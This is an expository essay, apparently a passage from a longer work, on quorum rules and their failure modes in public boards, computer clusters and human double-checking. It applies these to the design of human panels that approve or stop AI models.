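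ICANN could make this exchange only because its rule was partly procedural. It had designed the sites to allow ceremonies with staff alone in a disaster, and it revised its written policy on 6 April to permit the new options. The cryptologists' rule had no such emergency exception. An exception prevents lockout, but the quorum's protection is then only as strong as the process for declaring an emergency. ICANN's process was fairly strong, because it consulted the key holders, the auditor and outside specialists, and the full board voted in public view. A company that let one executive declare an emergency would in effect have a one-person rule.

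The ceremony also produced signatures for nine months instead of three, so no further ceremony was necessary until about February 2021. This took little extra time once the quorum had met. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists signing logs for the three quarters with time stamps within 13 minutes of one another. However, ICANN then held signatures for later quarters that the key holders would normally have met to approve. Approving a longer period at once lets a quorum go longer without meeting, but it gives the members correspondingly fewer chances to reconsider.

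Davies later asked whether the design still made sense if travel could stop so completely. Both sites are in the United States. A third site elsewhere would make it easier to gather a quorum, but it would also be another place to defend, and each site would stand unused for longer, giving intruders more time. A spare key could take over after a disaster, but only if ICANN stored it apart from the main key, to avoid what Davies calls "fate sharing", and protected it equally well. Davies also raised the possibility of relying less on physical travel and more on sharing the essential elements electronically, which would make the process depend on networks and software instead of open borders.

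### Legal rules for boards that fall short

When a public board loses members, the remaining members have a strong incentive to read the law in a way that lets them continue. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between American employers and unions, tried this in 2007. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. At the end of that year it had four members and knew that two were about to leave.

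The law allowed the board to delegate its powers to a group of at least three members and set that group's quorum at two. The four members therefore delegated all the board's powers to a group of three, one of whom was about to leave office. The group had three members from 28 to 31 December. The remaining two then acted as its quorum for 27 months and decided almost 600 cases.

In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the board's two remaining members had no authority to decide cases on their own. A group that receives the board's powers must keep three members for as long as it uses them. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, the board could satisfy the law by including a third member for one minute before that person's term expired, and the quorum of three would mean nothing. Two members may still decide a case when the third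 has to step aside from it, because the group still has three members.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought this distinction had no basis in the text. Under the law, a vacancy "shall not impair the right of the remaining members" to exercise the board's powers, and the reason for an absence normally doesn't matter under a quorum rule. The dissenters thought the provision was meant to keep the board working in an orderly way when it was short of members. The majority answered that if Congress had wanted to keep the board open above all else, it would not have raised the quorum from two to three in 1947.

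The disagreement is about what absence means, and designers of oversight panels can settle it beforehand. A member on a plane and a member who has resigned are both unavailable, but the one on the plane will return, while the resignation leaves a seat that someone can fill. A rule that lets the remaining members act during a flight may be far too lenient if it also lets them act for two years without a replacement.

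Decisions made without a quorum can also be ruled void after they have taken effect. Several appeals courts had accepted the two members' authority before the Supreme Court rejected it. If a company's depleted panel approves the release of an AI model, voiding that approval later will not recover copies that others have already downloaded. A void order to shut a model down does less lasting damage, because the company can usually restart it. The Supreme Court expressly did not address powers that the board had earlier delegated to its general counsel and regional directors, so losing the quorum did not automatically end authority given to named officials in advance.

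The US House of Representatives has a more explicit rule. The Constitution requires a majority of the House for a quorum, and the House counts all members who are "chosen, sworn, and living". After an attack, many members might be alive but missing, injured or stranded. They would still count towards the total, so the members able to attend might never make up a majority.

Since 2005 the House has had a procedure for this case. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* (2005) sets out the steps, which the House must complete in order and without adjourning:

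1. It deals with a motion to compel absent members to attend.
2. It calls the roll for 72 hours, not counting recesses, without reaching a quorum.
3. The Sergeant-at-Arms, its chief security officer, reports that a catastrophe is to blame and lists who is dead, incapacitated, unable to attend or unaccounted for. The Speaker announces the findings.
4. It calls the roll for another 24 hours, again without reaching a quorum.

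The members who answer the last call become the provisional number of the House, and a majority of them is a quorum. If 90 answered in a chamber of 435, 46 would be a quorum and 24 votes could pass a bill.

The House therefore lowers the threshold in response to silence only after a long timeout and an investigation of the cause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* also bars the remaining members from using the provisional quorum to remove a member who is able to serve but unable to attend. If absent members appear, the threshold rises again. The officers must update the report every day the House meets under the rule.

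A provisional quorum needs these safeguards because it gives up a useful property of majorities. Two separate groups cannot both contain more than half of the same membership, which is why computer clusters often rely on majority rules. If a quorum is a majority of whoever answers, two groups in different cities could each believe they have one. The House depends on a single official roll call to prevent that.

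Nobody knows whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. When a member objected in 2005 that it was unconstitutional, the Speaker declined to decide the question. The House voted 224 to 192 to go ahead, then adopted the whole rules package 220 to 195. Marquette (2020) reported in *What's in a House quorum?* that nobody had triggered or challenged the provision by June 2020. If survivors had to use it, they might find out only afterwards whether their laws were valid.

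During the pandemic the House used proxies instead. From May 2020 an absent member could name a colleague to vote on their behalf and still count towards the quorum. Each member could act for up to ten others, so 20 people in the chamber, each counting for as many as eleven, could in principle make up a quorum of 218. Proxies preserve independent judgement if every absent member decides how to vote and can pass on the decision, but this works only for absent members who can still be reached. Republicans challenged the change in court.

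A quorum can also fail because someone outside it removes its members. The US National Labor Relations Board has five seats and a quorum of three, so a full board can lose two members and still act. Two seats were already empty in January 2025, when President Trump fired a third member, Gwynne Wilcox. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) reports that the board could then receive complaints but could not decide them or certify union elections. The blog calls the board so fragile that a single vacancy can freeze it, but this is true only when two seats are already empty. A judge reinstated Wilcox in March, and the Supreme Court suspended that order in April. The Senate restored the quorum that December by confirming new members.

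The legal protection against such removals has since become much weaker. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). By September the government was arguing that this ruling had settled Wilcox's case too. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, also lost its quorum because of firings in January 2025. In November 2026 the dispute over two of its members was still unresolved, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board's independence.

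The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, had two vacancies among its five seats in November 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Taps DOJ Lawyer To Serve On EEOC*. That left exactly the three members it needs for a quorum, with a nominee waiting for one of the empty seats.

The Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections and sets voluntary standards for voting machines, lost all its members in July 2026, four months before the midterm elections. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* that career staff could continue the daily work, but decisions on voting technology and standards might suffer. When staff keep up the routine work, a missing quorum can go unnoticed until a decision arises that only the members can make.

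## What computer clusters do when the network splits

Companies often keep copies of the same data on several computers, called a cluster, so that the loss of one doesn't stop the service. If the network splits, the computers on both sides may keep running and receiving requests. Engineers call it a "split brain" when both sides also keep accepting changes. One side might then sell the last seat on a flight to one customer while the other sells it to someone else.

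The usual protection is to accept a change only if a majority of the computers agree to it. *A Majority Consensus Approach to Concurrency Control* (1979) is an early source of this rule for copies of a database.

### Why two majorities always overlap

In a cluster of five, a majority is three. Two separate groups of three would need six computers, so any two majorities share at least one member. More generally, two groups of k members out of n share at least 2k − n members, which is at least one whenever k is more than half of n. If every computer records its vote and never votes for two conflicting decisions, those decisions cannot both win a majority, because the shared member can support only one of them.

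Suppose the network splits a cluster of five computers into groups of three and two. The three can continue, and the two must refuse all changes until the connection returns. Each group can work this out by counting the computers it can reach, as long as it knows the full number is five, so it doesn't need a message from the other group.

Suppose a cluster of five computers needs at least three to act, and the network splits it into groups of two, two and one. No group can act, even though all five computers are working. Lowering the threshold to two would let both pairs act, but they could make conflicting decisions.

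A cluster with an even number of computers can also deadlock, since four computers may split two and two. In *Database Cluster* (2026), the software company Dribl describes how an automated backup removed one computer from a cluster with an odd number, after which the cluster split in two. The company now plans to enforce odd numbers. But under a strict majority rule, an even split only stops both halves from accepting changes. If both halves keep accepting them, the fault is in how the cluster counts votes.

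### Slow or dead?

Counting tells a group whether it is large enough to act, but its members still have to reach a decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that they can't be certain of doing so if a slow member looks the same as a dead one. Each computer starts with a value of 0 or 1, and they must agree on one value. The proof makes these assumptions:

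- Every message arrives intact and exactly once, unlike the two generals' messages, but it may take any length of time.
- The computers may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts.
- At most one computer stops, without warning, and the others can't detect that it has stopped. No computer sends false messages.
- The computers follow fixed rules without random choices. The rules never lead to two different decisions, and both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes.

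The theorem is that any such rules allow some sequence of events in which no computer ever decides. The proof calls a state bivalent if either decision is still possible, and shows that the computers can remain in bivalent states forever:

1. At least one starting state is bivalent. If none were, some starting state that always led to 0 would differ from one that always led to 1 in a single computer's value. If that computer stopped immediately, the others couldn't tell the two states apart, so they would decide the same way in both.
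2. From any bivalent state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the state bivalent. Otherwise the outcome would at some point depend on a single step by a single computer. If that computer stopped just then, the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step.
3. Repeat step 2, giving each computer its turn and delivering its oldest message. Every message arrives, but the decision never does.

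No computer stops in this endless sequence. The mere possibility that one might stop is enough, because the rules must allow for it.

Fischer and colleagues did not conclude that agreement is impossible in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring a decision only with probability 1 instead of with certainty. They also proved that agreement is guaranteed if more than half of the computers are working at the start and none stops during the procedure. For a panel, this suggests that a member who resigns before a vote is less of a problem than one who stops responding during it.

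Practical clusters use timeouts so that they don't wait forever for a computer that has stopped responding. When the timeout expires, the cluster treats the computer as failed and replaces it, even though it may still be running.

### A wrong answer or no answer

A computer that can't reach the rest of its cluster may still receive questions. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved what engineers now call the CAP theorem, after the initials of three properties:

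- Consistency means that the copies behave like a single copy handling one request at a time. Anyone who reads a value after a change is complete gets the new value or a later one.
- Availability means that every working computer eventually answers every request it receives.
- Partition tolerance means that both promises hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The theorem states that, in a network without clocks or limits on message delay, no method of storing a value that users can read and change can guarantee both consistency and availability when messages can be lost. In the proof, the computers are split into two groups and every message between the groups is lost. A user changes the value in the first group, which must confirm the change because availability requires it to answer. Another user then reads the value from the second group, which must also answer. It has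 not received the change, so it returns the old value, which violates consistency.

A company with offices in London and Singapore would face the same choice. Suppose London withdraws approval for an AI model while the connection between the offices is down, and an operator in Singapore asks the local computer whether the model may run. The computer can answer "yes" from its old records or give no answer. Giving no answer is no safer if the model keeps running without one.

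Gilbert and Lynch proved that the same result holds even when the computers have timers that run at the same rate and the network either delivers a message within a known time or loses it. But with timers, a computer can ensure that its answers are out of date only if messages have been lost. It asks a central computer for the current value, waits long enough for a reply, and uses its own last known value only if none comes. Without timers, no method can guarantee this while always answering, because a computer can't tell a lost message from a late one.

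A partition doesn't have to shut everything down or corrupt the data, though people sometimes read the theorem that way. The theorem's definition of availability requires an answer even from a computer that has lost contact with all the others, which is stricter than most users need. Under a majority rule, the smaller side becomes unavailable, but users who can reach the larger side may notice nothing.

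### Orders from a deposed leader

Many clusters have a leader that handles all requests, so they need a way to replace it without ending up with two. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a widely used method that divides time into numbered terms. Each computer votes at most once per term, and a new leader needs votes from a majority of the full cluster. A change becomes final only after the leader has copied it to a majority.

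Suppose computer A leads a cluster of five in term 4:

1. The network separates A and B from C, D and E. A still acts as leader and can copy changes to B, but two copies out of five are not enough to make a change final.
2. The other three stop receiving A's regular signals. Each waits for a random period, typically a fraction of a second, so that they rarely all stand for election at once. C's wait ends first. It starts term 5 and wins with three votes, including its own.
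3. The connection returns. A's next order carries the number 4, and C, D and E reject it because they are in term 5. Their replies carry the higher number, so A steps down.
4. C overwrites any unfinished changes on A and B with its own records.

Voters also reject a candidate whose records are less up to date than their own, which stops the cluster from electing a leader that lacks a final change. Every final change is stored on a majority of the computers, and a candidate needs a majority of the votes to win. Any majority that could elect a leader therefore includes at least one computer that has the change and would reject a candidate without it.

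Term numbers help only machines that have received the new one. B has received only term 4, so it keeps following A until the connection returns. If A could also send orders to a machine outside the cluster, that machine would have to check the term number itself, and could reject A's orders only if it had already received term 5. A time-limited permission could close this gap by making A's authority expire without any message, provided the clocks are reliable.

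### Quorums that shrink

A majority of five can't survive the loss of three members, even if they leave one at a time. Jajodia and Mutchler (1990), in *Dynamic Voting Algorithms for Maintaining the Consistency of a Replicated Database*, proposed letting the quorum shrink. The next change needs more than half of the computers that took part in the last one, instead of more than half of the original five. If exactly half are present, a computer chosen in advance breaks the tie. Their example runs as follows:

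| What happens | Who took part in the last change | Who can make the next one |
|---|---|---|
| All five are connected | A, B, C, D, E | Any three |
| C can reach only D and E, and they make a change | C, D, E | Any two of these three |
| C can reach only E, and they make a change | C, E | Both, or C alone as tie-breaker |
| C and E lose contact | C, E | C alone |
| C fails, and the other four reconnect | C, E | Nobody |

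In the last row, four healthy computers are connected. A fixed majority rule would let them continue, but under dynamic voting they have to wait for C.

Even so, Jajodia and Mutchler calculated that dynamic voting with a tie-breaker keeps a database available more of the time than any fixed voting rule if there are at least four copies and only the computers fail. It also did better in every five-computer network they examined when only the links failed. The order of events matters. If five computers split directly into groups of two, two and one, dynamic voting can't help, because no group contains a majority of the five. If they first split into three and two, and the group of three updates the database before one of them drops out, the remaining two can continue.

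The provisional quorum of the US House of Representatives also shrinks, but it depends on who answers a roll call. Dynamic voting requires a majority of the previous group to take part in each reduction, so two separated groups can't both shrink into valid quorums. If an oversight panel used dynamic voting, however, an attacker who cut off its members one by one could leave all the authority with a single person, which the quorum was supposed to prevent. The panel would need to set a minimum quorum size.

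Changing the membership is also risky if a member loses its record of the change. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) describes such a fault in RethinkDB, a database based on Raft. In a cluster of five computers, A and B can't reach D and E, but C can reach everyone. An administrator tells D to reduce the cluster to two members, so D removes A, B and C. Unlike Raft, RethinkDB makes a removed computer delete its log, so C loses its record of the removal. A and B haven't received the change either, and C goes back to answering them. D and E are now a majority of the new cluster, while A, B and C are still a majority of the old one.

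Adding computers to a cluster can also split it. In October 2020, GitHub, the software-hosting company, added new computers too quickly during a routine upgrade of the service that coordinates its other systems. The new computers elected a second leader and in effect formed a second cluster, and the resulting incident lasted two hours and 32 minutes.

### Restarting without a majority

If three members of a five-computer cluster are destroyed, the other two can wait forever for a majority. An administrator has to manually reconfigure them as the whole cluster, which replaces the quorum's decision with the administrator's.

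In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*. Amazon divides each region into zones, separate data centres that can back one another up, and advises customers to spread their systems across them. According to the company's statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates were badly impaired while the third was working. A cluster with one computer in each zone would have been left with one of three. The zones were a safeguard against independent faults, but the war was a common cause that impaired two of them. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that losing two zones at once defeated the standard recovery plans.

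The danger of a forced restart depends on what has happened to the missing computers. Coroot, a software vendor, distinguishes a shortened history from a forked one. If the missing computers have failed, the survivors may lack the last few seconds of changes, but their records are still valid. If the missing computers are still running and accepting changes, the cluster has two histories that can't simply be merged. An administrator should therefore make sure the missing computers are off, for example by having someone cut their power, before restarting the rest.

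grokdatum's *The Split-Brain Nightmare*, an anonymous and undated account that may be invented, describes an operator who restarted the smaller side of a split cluster. The team spent eight hours reconciling the records by hand. Afterwards it required two people and a manager's approval for such a restart, and added a program that refuses one if the other computers are reachable. But in a split the others are unreachable, so the program would allow the restart exactly when it is most dangerous. Only the human approvals would guard against a repeat.

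### What goes wrong in practice

The theorems describe what the best possible rules can do, while real software often does worse. Alquraan and colleagues studied 136 failures that partitions caused in 25 widely used systems. They took 88 from developers' public records of faults and 16 from the reports of a testing project called Jepsen, and produced the other 32 with a testing tool of their own. They found the following:

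- About 80% were catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees. (The paper's count by system gives a slightly lower share, 104 of 136, or 76%.) The most common result was lost data.
- About 90% gave users no error or warning, and the warnings in the rest were confusing.
- 21% did damage that remained after the network recovered.
- 88% could occur when the network isolated a single computer.
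- 29% came from partial partitions, in which two groups can't reach each other but a third can reach both.

Choosing a leader was the weakest point and played a part in 40% of the failures. The most common flaw was having two leaders at once, even though 15 of the systems used majority voting to prevent that. In MongoDB, VoltDB and RethinkDB, an isolated leader could no longer make changes but still returned data from its own copy, which might be out of date.

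These percentages don't measure how often a partition causes harm, because the sample doesn't include partitions that a system survived. Alquraan and colleagues also left out faults that developers had marked as minor and any that a simple crash could have caused, which probably raised the share of catastrophic failures. The study is better evidence of how systems fail. Nearly half of the failures required developers to redesign part of the system, and 83% could be reproduced with only three computers.

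Partial partitions are especially relevant to people, who often talk through an intermediary. In one MongoDB example, A and B can't reach each other, but both can reach a third computer that helps choose the leader. B receives no messages from A and becomes leader, and the third computer signals A to step down. A then receives no messages from B and takes over again, and the cycle repeats until the network recovers. *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, examined 13 systems and again attributed the failures mainly to design flaws.

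A network can also fail in only one direction. Alquraan and colleagues cite a server that could send messages but not receive any. Its backup kept getting the signal that all was well, so it never took over.

### GitHub's 43 seconds

On 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and its network hub there. Staff restored it in 43 seconds, but the service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

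GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes what happened when a network break cut off the company's main data centre. A program called Orchestrator, which uses Raft, decided which copy of each database should accept changes. During the break, its computers on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a quorum without the main data centre and began moving that role to copies on the West Coast. The main data centre held several seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest databases. Once the connection returned, the West Coast began accepting new changes, so each side had records that the other lacked.

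The quorum had worked as intended, and its members agreed on which copy should lead. But that copy could be incomplete, because the databases sent their changes across the country with a delay. Many of GitHub's programs also ran on the East Coast and didn't work properly over the slower connection to a database on the West Coast.

By the time engineers were working out how to move the databases back, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of changes. Discarding these would have restored the service sooner, but the engineers chose to keep users' data despite the long disruption. They paused some services and restored copies from backups, which took hours because the files were large. GitHub reported that no user data was lost, although staff had to reconcile the stranded changes by hand. About 200,000 automatic notifications to other companies' systems expired in the queue.

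If GitHub had waited a minute before switching, the disruption would have lasted a minute instead of a day, though waiting would have gained nothing if the data centre had been on fire. The software couldn't detect which situation it was in, so its timeout should have reflected how hard a mistaken switch would be to reverse. In response, GitHub stopped Orchestrator from automatically moving leading copies between regions.

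Similar failures still occur. During an Amazon outage on 20 October 2025, the cloud company Heroku had to manually correct some replacements that its systems had started automatically after losing their connections. *Report on our investigation* (Crowley, 2025) describes how the same outage affected PlanetScale, which runs databases for other companies. PlanetScale's management system failed but the databases stayed up, which Crowley credits to a design that isolates the parts from one another. Later in the outage, partial partitions between Amazon's zones disrupted some customers' databases.

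On 5 October 2026 a partial network failure delayed jobs on GitHub's automation service for more than three and a half hours. According to Network Incidents, requests to unreachable databases waited to time out and piled up until the service ran out of memory. A healthy region then had trouble handling the jobs that GitHub moved to it.

### Would the same rules work for people?

If a member of a panel stops answering, the others can often find out more than a computer could, by ringing the member's home, asking an airline whether a plane has landed or sending someone to knock on the door. They can recognise a colleague's voice, though this is weaker evidence now that software can imitate voices. They can also improvise, as GitHub's engineers did when they locked the tools that might have changed the system further.

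But people are less reliable than computers when they belong to both majorities and must remember the first decision and refuse to contradict it. Someone who joins two emergency calls in one night may forget the exact wording of the first decision, or fail to notice that the second group is asking the same question in other words. Like RethinkDB's computer C, this person could give two conflicting decisions the last vote each needs for a majority. A panel can reduce the risk by numbering its decisions and having each member read out the latest number they know before voting. A member who changes their mind should call for a new decision instead of quietly supporting another group.

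Raft and dynamic voting also assume that members don't lie. A dishonest overseer could vote yes on both calls, and in a three-of-five quorum that overseer may be the only member the two groups share. In a four-of-five quorum, any two groups share at least three members, so one liar can't complete both quorums. But requiring four votes makes lockout more likely. If each member answers 95% of the time, independently of the others, a four-of-five quorum forms 97.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for three of five.

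A replaced overseer may not know about the replacement. Suppose the invented company appoints a deputy while its head of safety is on the plane. The head of safety lands, sees an old request and approves it with credentials that still work. A machine can reject this approval if every approval must include the current panel's number, but an operator who takes orders by phone might not think to ask for it. The computer that led in term 4 steps down as soon as it receives a higher term number, but a person may dispute the replacement, as Gwynne Wilcox did after her removal from the National Labor Relations Board.

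Majority overlap also disappears if one person can order a stop. With n overseers, a group of s who approve a start and a group of t who order a stop are sure to share a member only if s + t is more than n. If there are three overseers, and starting takes two while stopping takes one, the total is exactly three, so overlap isn't guaranteed. If a cable fault separates two overseers in London from one in Singapore, the one in Singapore can order a stop while the two in London, unaware of it, approve a restart. To prevent this conflict, the system could stay stopped until two overseers approve a restart that quotes the number of the latest stop order. The London overseers couldn't quote the number of an order they hadn't received, so the system would stay off until the two offices were back in contact. This is a good default if the system is safe when stopped.

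## Experiments on people who check each other or work apart

A person who hears nothing from a colleague, or who has only half the facts, guesses at the rest, whereas a computer in a cluster acts only on the messages it has received. Psychologists have studied these guesses in games played for money, and other researchers have observed people at work in hospitals and in teams spread over several countries. Because the psychologists controlled what each player knew, they could show that a difference in knowledge changed the players' choices. Most of the evidence on double-checking and dispersed teams is observational, so it is more realistic but weaker evidence of cause and effect.

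### Taking a joint risk

In theory, generals who insist on certainty never attack, because messengers who might be captured can't give them common knowledge. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker ran four experiments with 1,033 people to test what people do, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In their online game, one player was a butcher and the other a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit, or they could earn more by making hot dogs and buns to sell together, but only if both chose to.

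The researchers varied what players knew about this opportunity. Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave rounded results in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015):

| Type of knowledge | What the player knew | Took the joint risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private | That working together would pay more, but not whether the partner knew | about 15% |
| Shared | Also that the partner knew (and, in one version, that the partner knew the player knew) | about 50% |
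| Common | A loudspeaker had announced it to both | about 85% |

Rubinstein's ideal players would never take the risk with shared knowledge, but half of these people did. That is better than the theory predicts, though it may not be good enough for a dangerous decision. If two partners with the same type of knowledge choose independently, these percentages imply the following outcomes:

| Type of knowledge | Both take the risk | One takes it alone | Neither takes it |
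|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| Shared | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Common | 72% | 26% | 2% |

Someone is most likely to act alone when knowledge is shared but not common. If a company phones two overseers separately and tells each that the other has been informed, they are more likely to act together than if each knew only their own part, but the chance that one acts alone also doubles. A conference call would avoid much of that risk.

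*You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) reports a different result. Players did best if both picked the same high-paying option, and they were advised to pick it. Pairs coordinated more often when they exchanged this advice as confirmed messages than when they heard it in a public announcement. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, waiting for confirmations leads players to hold back. People may treat a confirmation as a promise, which would make it useful as long as it arrives.

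### The canteen game

Thomas and colleagues told players what their partners knew. Overseers in an emergency usually have to work that out for themselves. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) designed a game in which players must do the same.

Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen for coffee. Going to their separate offices is almost as good. The outcome is very bad if one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, or if either goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

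Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't be sure that the canteen is safe, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and be unsure whether the canteen is safe. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and every earlier time. Both players can be certain of matching only if they always go to the office. This is Rubinstein's chain of reasoning with bus times in place of messages.

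Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each player started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. In each round, players chose the canteen or the office and said how certain they were that their colleague would make the same choice. A player who was fully certain lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to the office, and $9.21 if they went to different places. Two players who chose the office with full certainty in every round would each have kept $9.80. Players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs still had money after ten rounds. In a separate group, 122 students in Denmark played up to 30 rounds with imaginary money and kept about a quarter of it.

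When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 86% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half of the pairs went to different places. Experience did not stop these mismatches. After a mismatch, players became less certain, and those on Mechanical Turk chose the canteen slightly less often, but this only moved later mismatches to earlier arrival times.

Afterwards, Bolander and colleagues asked the players what time they would have agreed on beforehand as safe for going to the canteen. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that there is no such time. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. The researchers acknowledge that some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. But 12 other students heard the rules read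 aloud and then played a version with numbered cards and coloured stones. In interviews, most of them also believed in a safe cut-off.

I think the players who chose the canteen at 8:10 chose sensibly, because their colleagues would arrive by 8:20 and almost always choose the canteen too, so going to the office would have caused a mismatch. A cut-off only moves the risk of a mismatch to the people who arrive near it, and the mistake was to think it removes that risk. Overseers would have the same problem if they agreed to act together after, say, three confirmations.

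People recognise many situations that create common knowledge, but some also infer it where it doesn't exist. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards stood in the open and saw each other watching, 89.5% of participants accepted that each guard knew that the other knew, and so on without limit. When the guards watched from places where neither could see the other, 17.5% still accepted this, although neither guard had any reason to think that the other knew. In an earlier study with written stories and 60 participants, 23.3% made the same error when only one character knew that the other had seen an event.

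Those participants were judging fictional characters and had nothing to lose, but their answers suggest that an open meeting is a good way to make overseers understand that they all know something. The answers also suggest that some people will assume this shared understanding without a meeting.

### When the second checker already knows the answer

Overseers who can't reach one another can still judge a case separately, which may be an advantage. Hospitals have long used a small quorum of this kind. For many drugs, two nurses must check the patient and the dose before one of them gives the drug.

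In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's result, and they then compare answers. In a "primed" check, the first nurse reveals the answer beforehand, perhaps by holding up a syringe and asking, "Five millilitres, right?" Suppose each nurse working alone would miss one error in twenty. Two independent checks would miss one in 400, but if the second nurse always agrees with the first, the pair would still miss one in twenty.

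Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses almost always did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Westbrook and colleagues found that these non-independent, or "primed", checks reduced the number and severity of errors no more than single checks did. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

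Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* found fewer and less serious errors in doses that nurses double-checked without being required to. This could mean people check more carefully when they choose to. But the nurses were not randomly assigned, so those who made optional checks may have been more careful anyway or had more time. The study also provides little evidence on how well independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them.

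*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 hospital studies, which Patient Safety Solutions lists as two randomised trials, one randomised simulation and ten observational studies. The review found too little evidence to link double-checking with fewer errors or less harm, partly because most of the studies that compared double-checking with single-checking neither defined nor measured independent checking.

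Readers of the review disagree about how discouraging it is. Three of the 13 studies were of good quality. PSNet's summary (2019) counts one of these as favourable to double-checking, while NursingCenter (2019) counts two. NursingCenter also notes that only seven of the 13 studies tested whether double-checking was associated with errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That seems reasonable to me, since a lack of good studies isn't evidence that the method fails.

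One older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per thousand doses with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of about 29%. A second nurse who independently caught nine errors in ten would have left about 0.3 per thousand. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the small reduction they found mattered to patients. If their double-checks took as long as those Westbrook and colleagues observed, nurses would have spent about 124 hours on them for each error avoided.

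Nurses can also record a double-check without doing most of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted errors and give a drug safely, participants did a median of one of the double-check's seven steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. The simulation had no comparison group, so it can't show how many errors a full double-check would have caught.

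The rule also depends on a second person being free. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, lists the lack of a second nurse as a major barrier, along with interruptions and heavy workloads. A busy ward may therefore lack a quorum even when everyone is in the same building.

A three-person panel that decides on the release of an AI model could easily slip into primed checking. If the head of safety presents a summary and recommends approval, the other two may check only whether the summary makes sense, and the three signatures would then reflect one person's judgement. The members could avoid this by each examining the evidence and recording a verdict before hearing anyone else's. They don't need to be in contact for that stage, so a broken connection would do little harm until they have to compare verdicts.

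### What silence means in a dispersed team

Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, studied 13 six-person teams of graduate students that never met as a whole. Each team had two members from each of three universities, in the United States and in Canada, Australia or Portugal, and had seven weeks to plan an internet business. Cramton used their 1,649 emails, records of their online chats, and essays that some of the students wrote afterwards to reconstruct who had known what at the time of each quarrel.

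All 13 teams had difficulty interpreting silence, and for six of them the problem was serious. A member who didn't answer might agree, disagree strongly, be on holiday, have a broken connection or not have noticed the question. Colleagues often took silence for consent. After one electronic vote, the American members of a team assumed that their silent Portuguese partners accepted the result. When the Americans finally asked, the partners replied that the others "had decided everything" and that they themselves knew nothing about the chosen idea.

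Another team made the opposite mistake. Its American members believed that Portugal was six hours ahead when it was five. The Portuguese members kept arriving for online meetings and finding nobody there, while a teammate concluded that colleagues who missed meetings were unwilling to work. The team took two weeks and four failed meetings to find the error.

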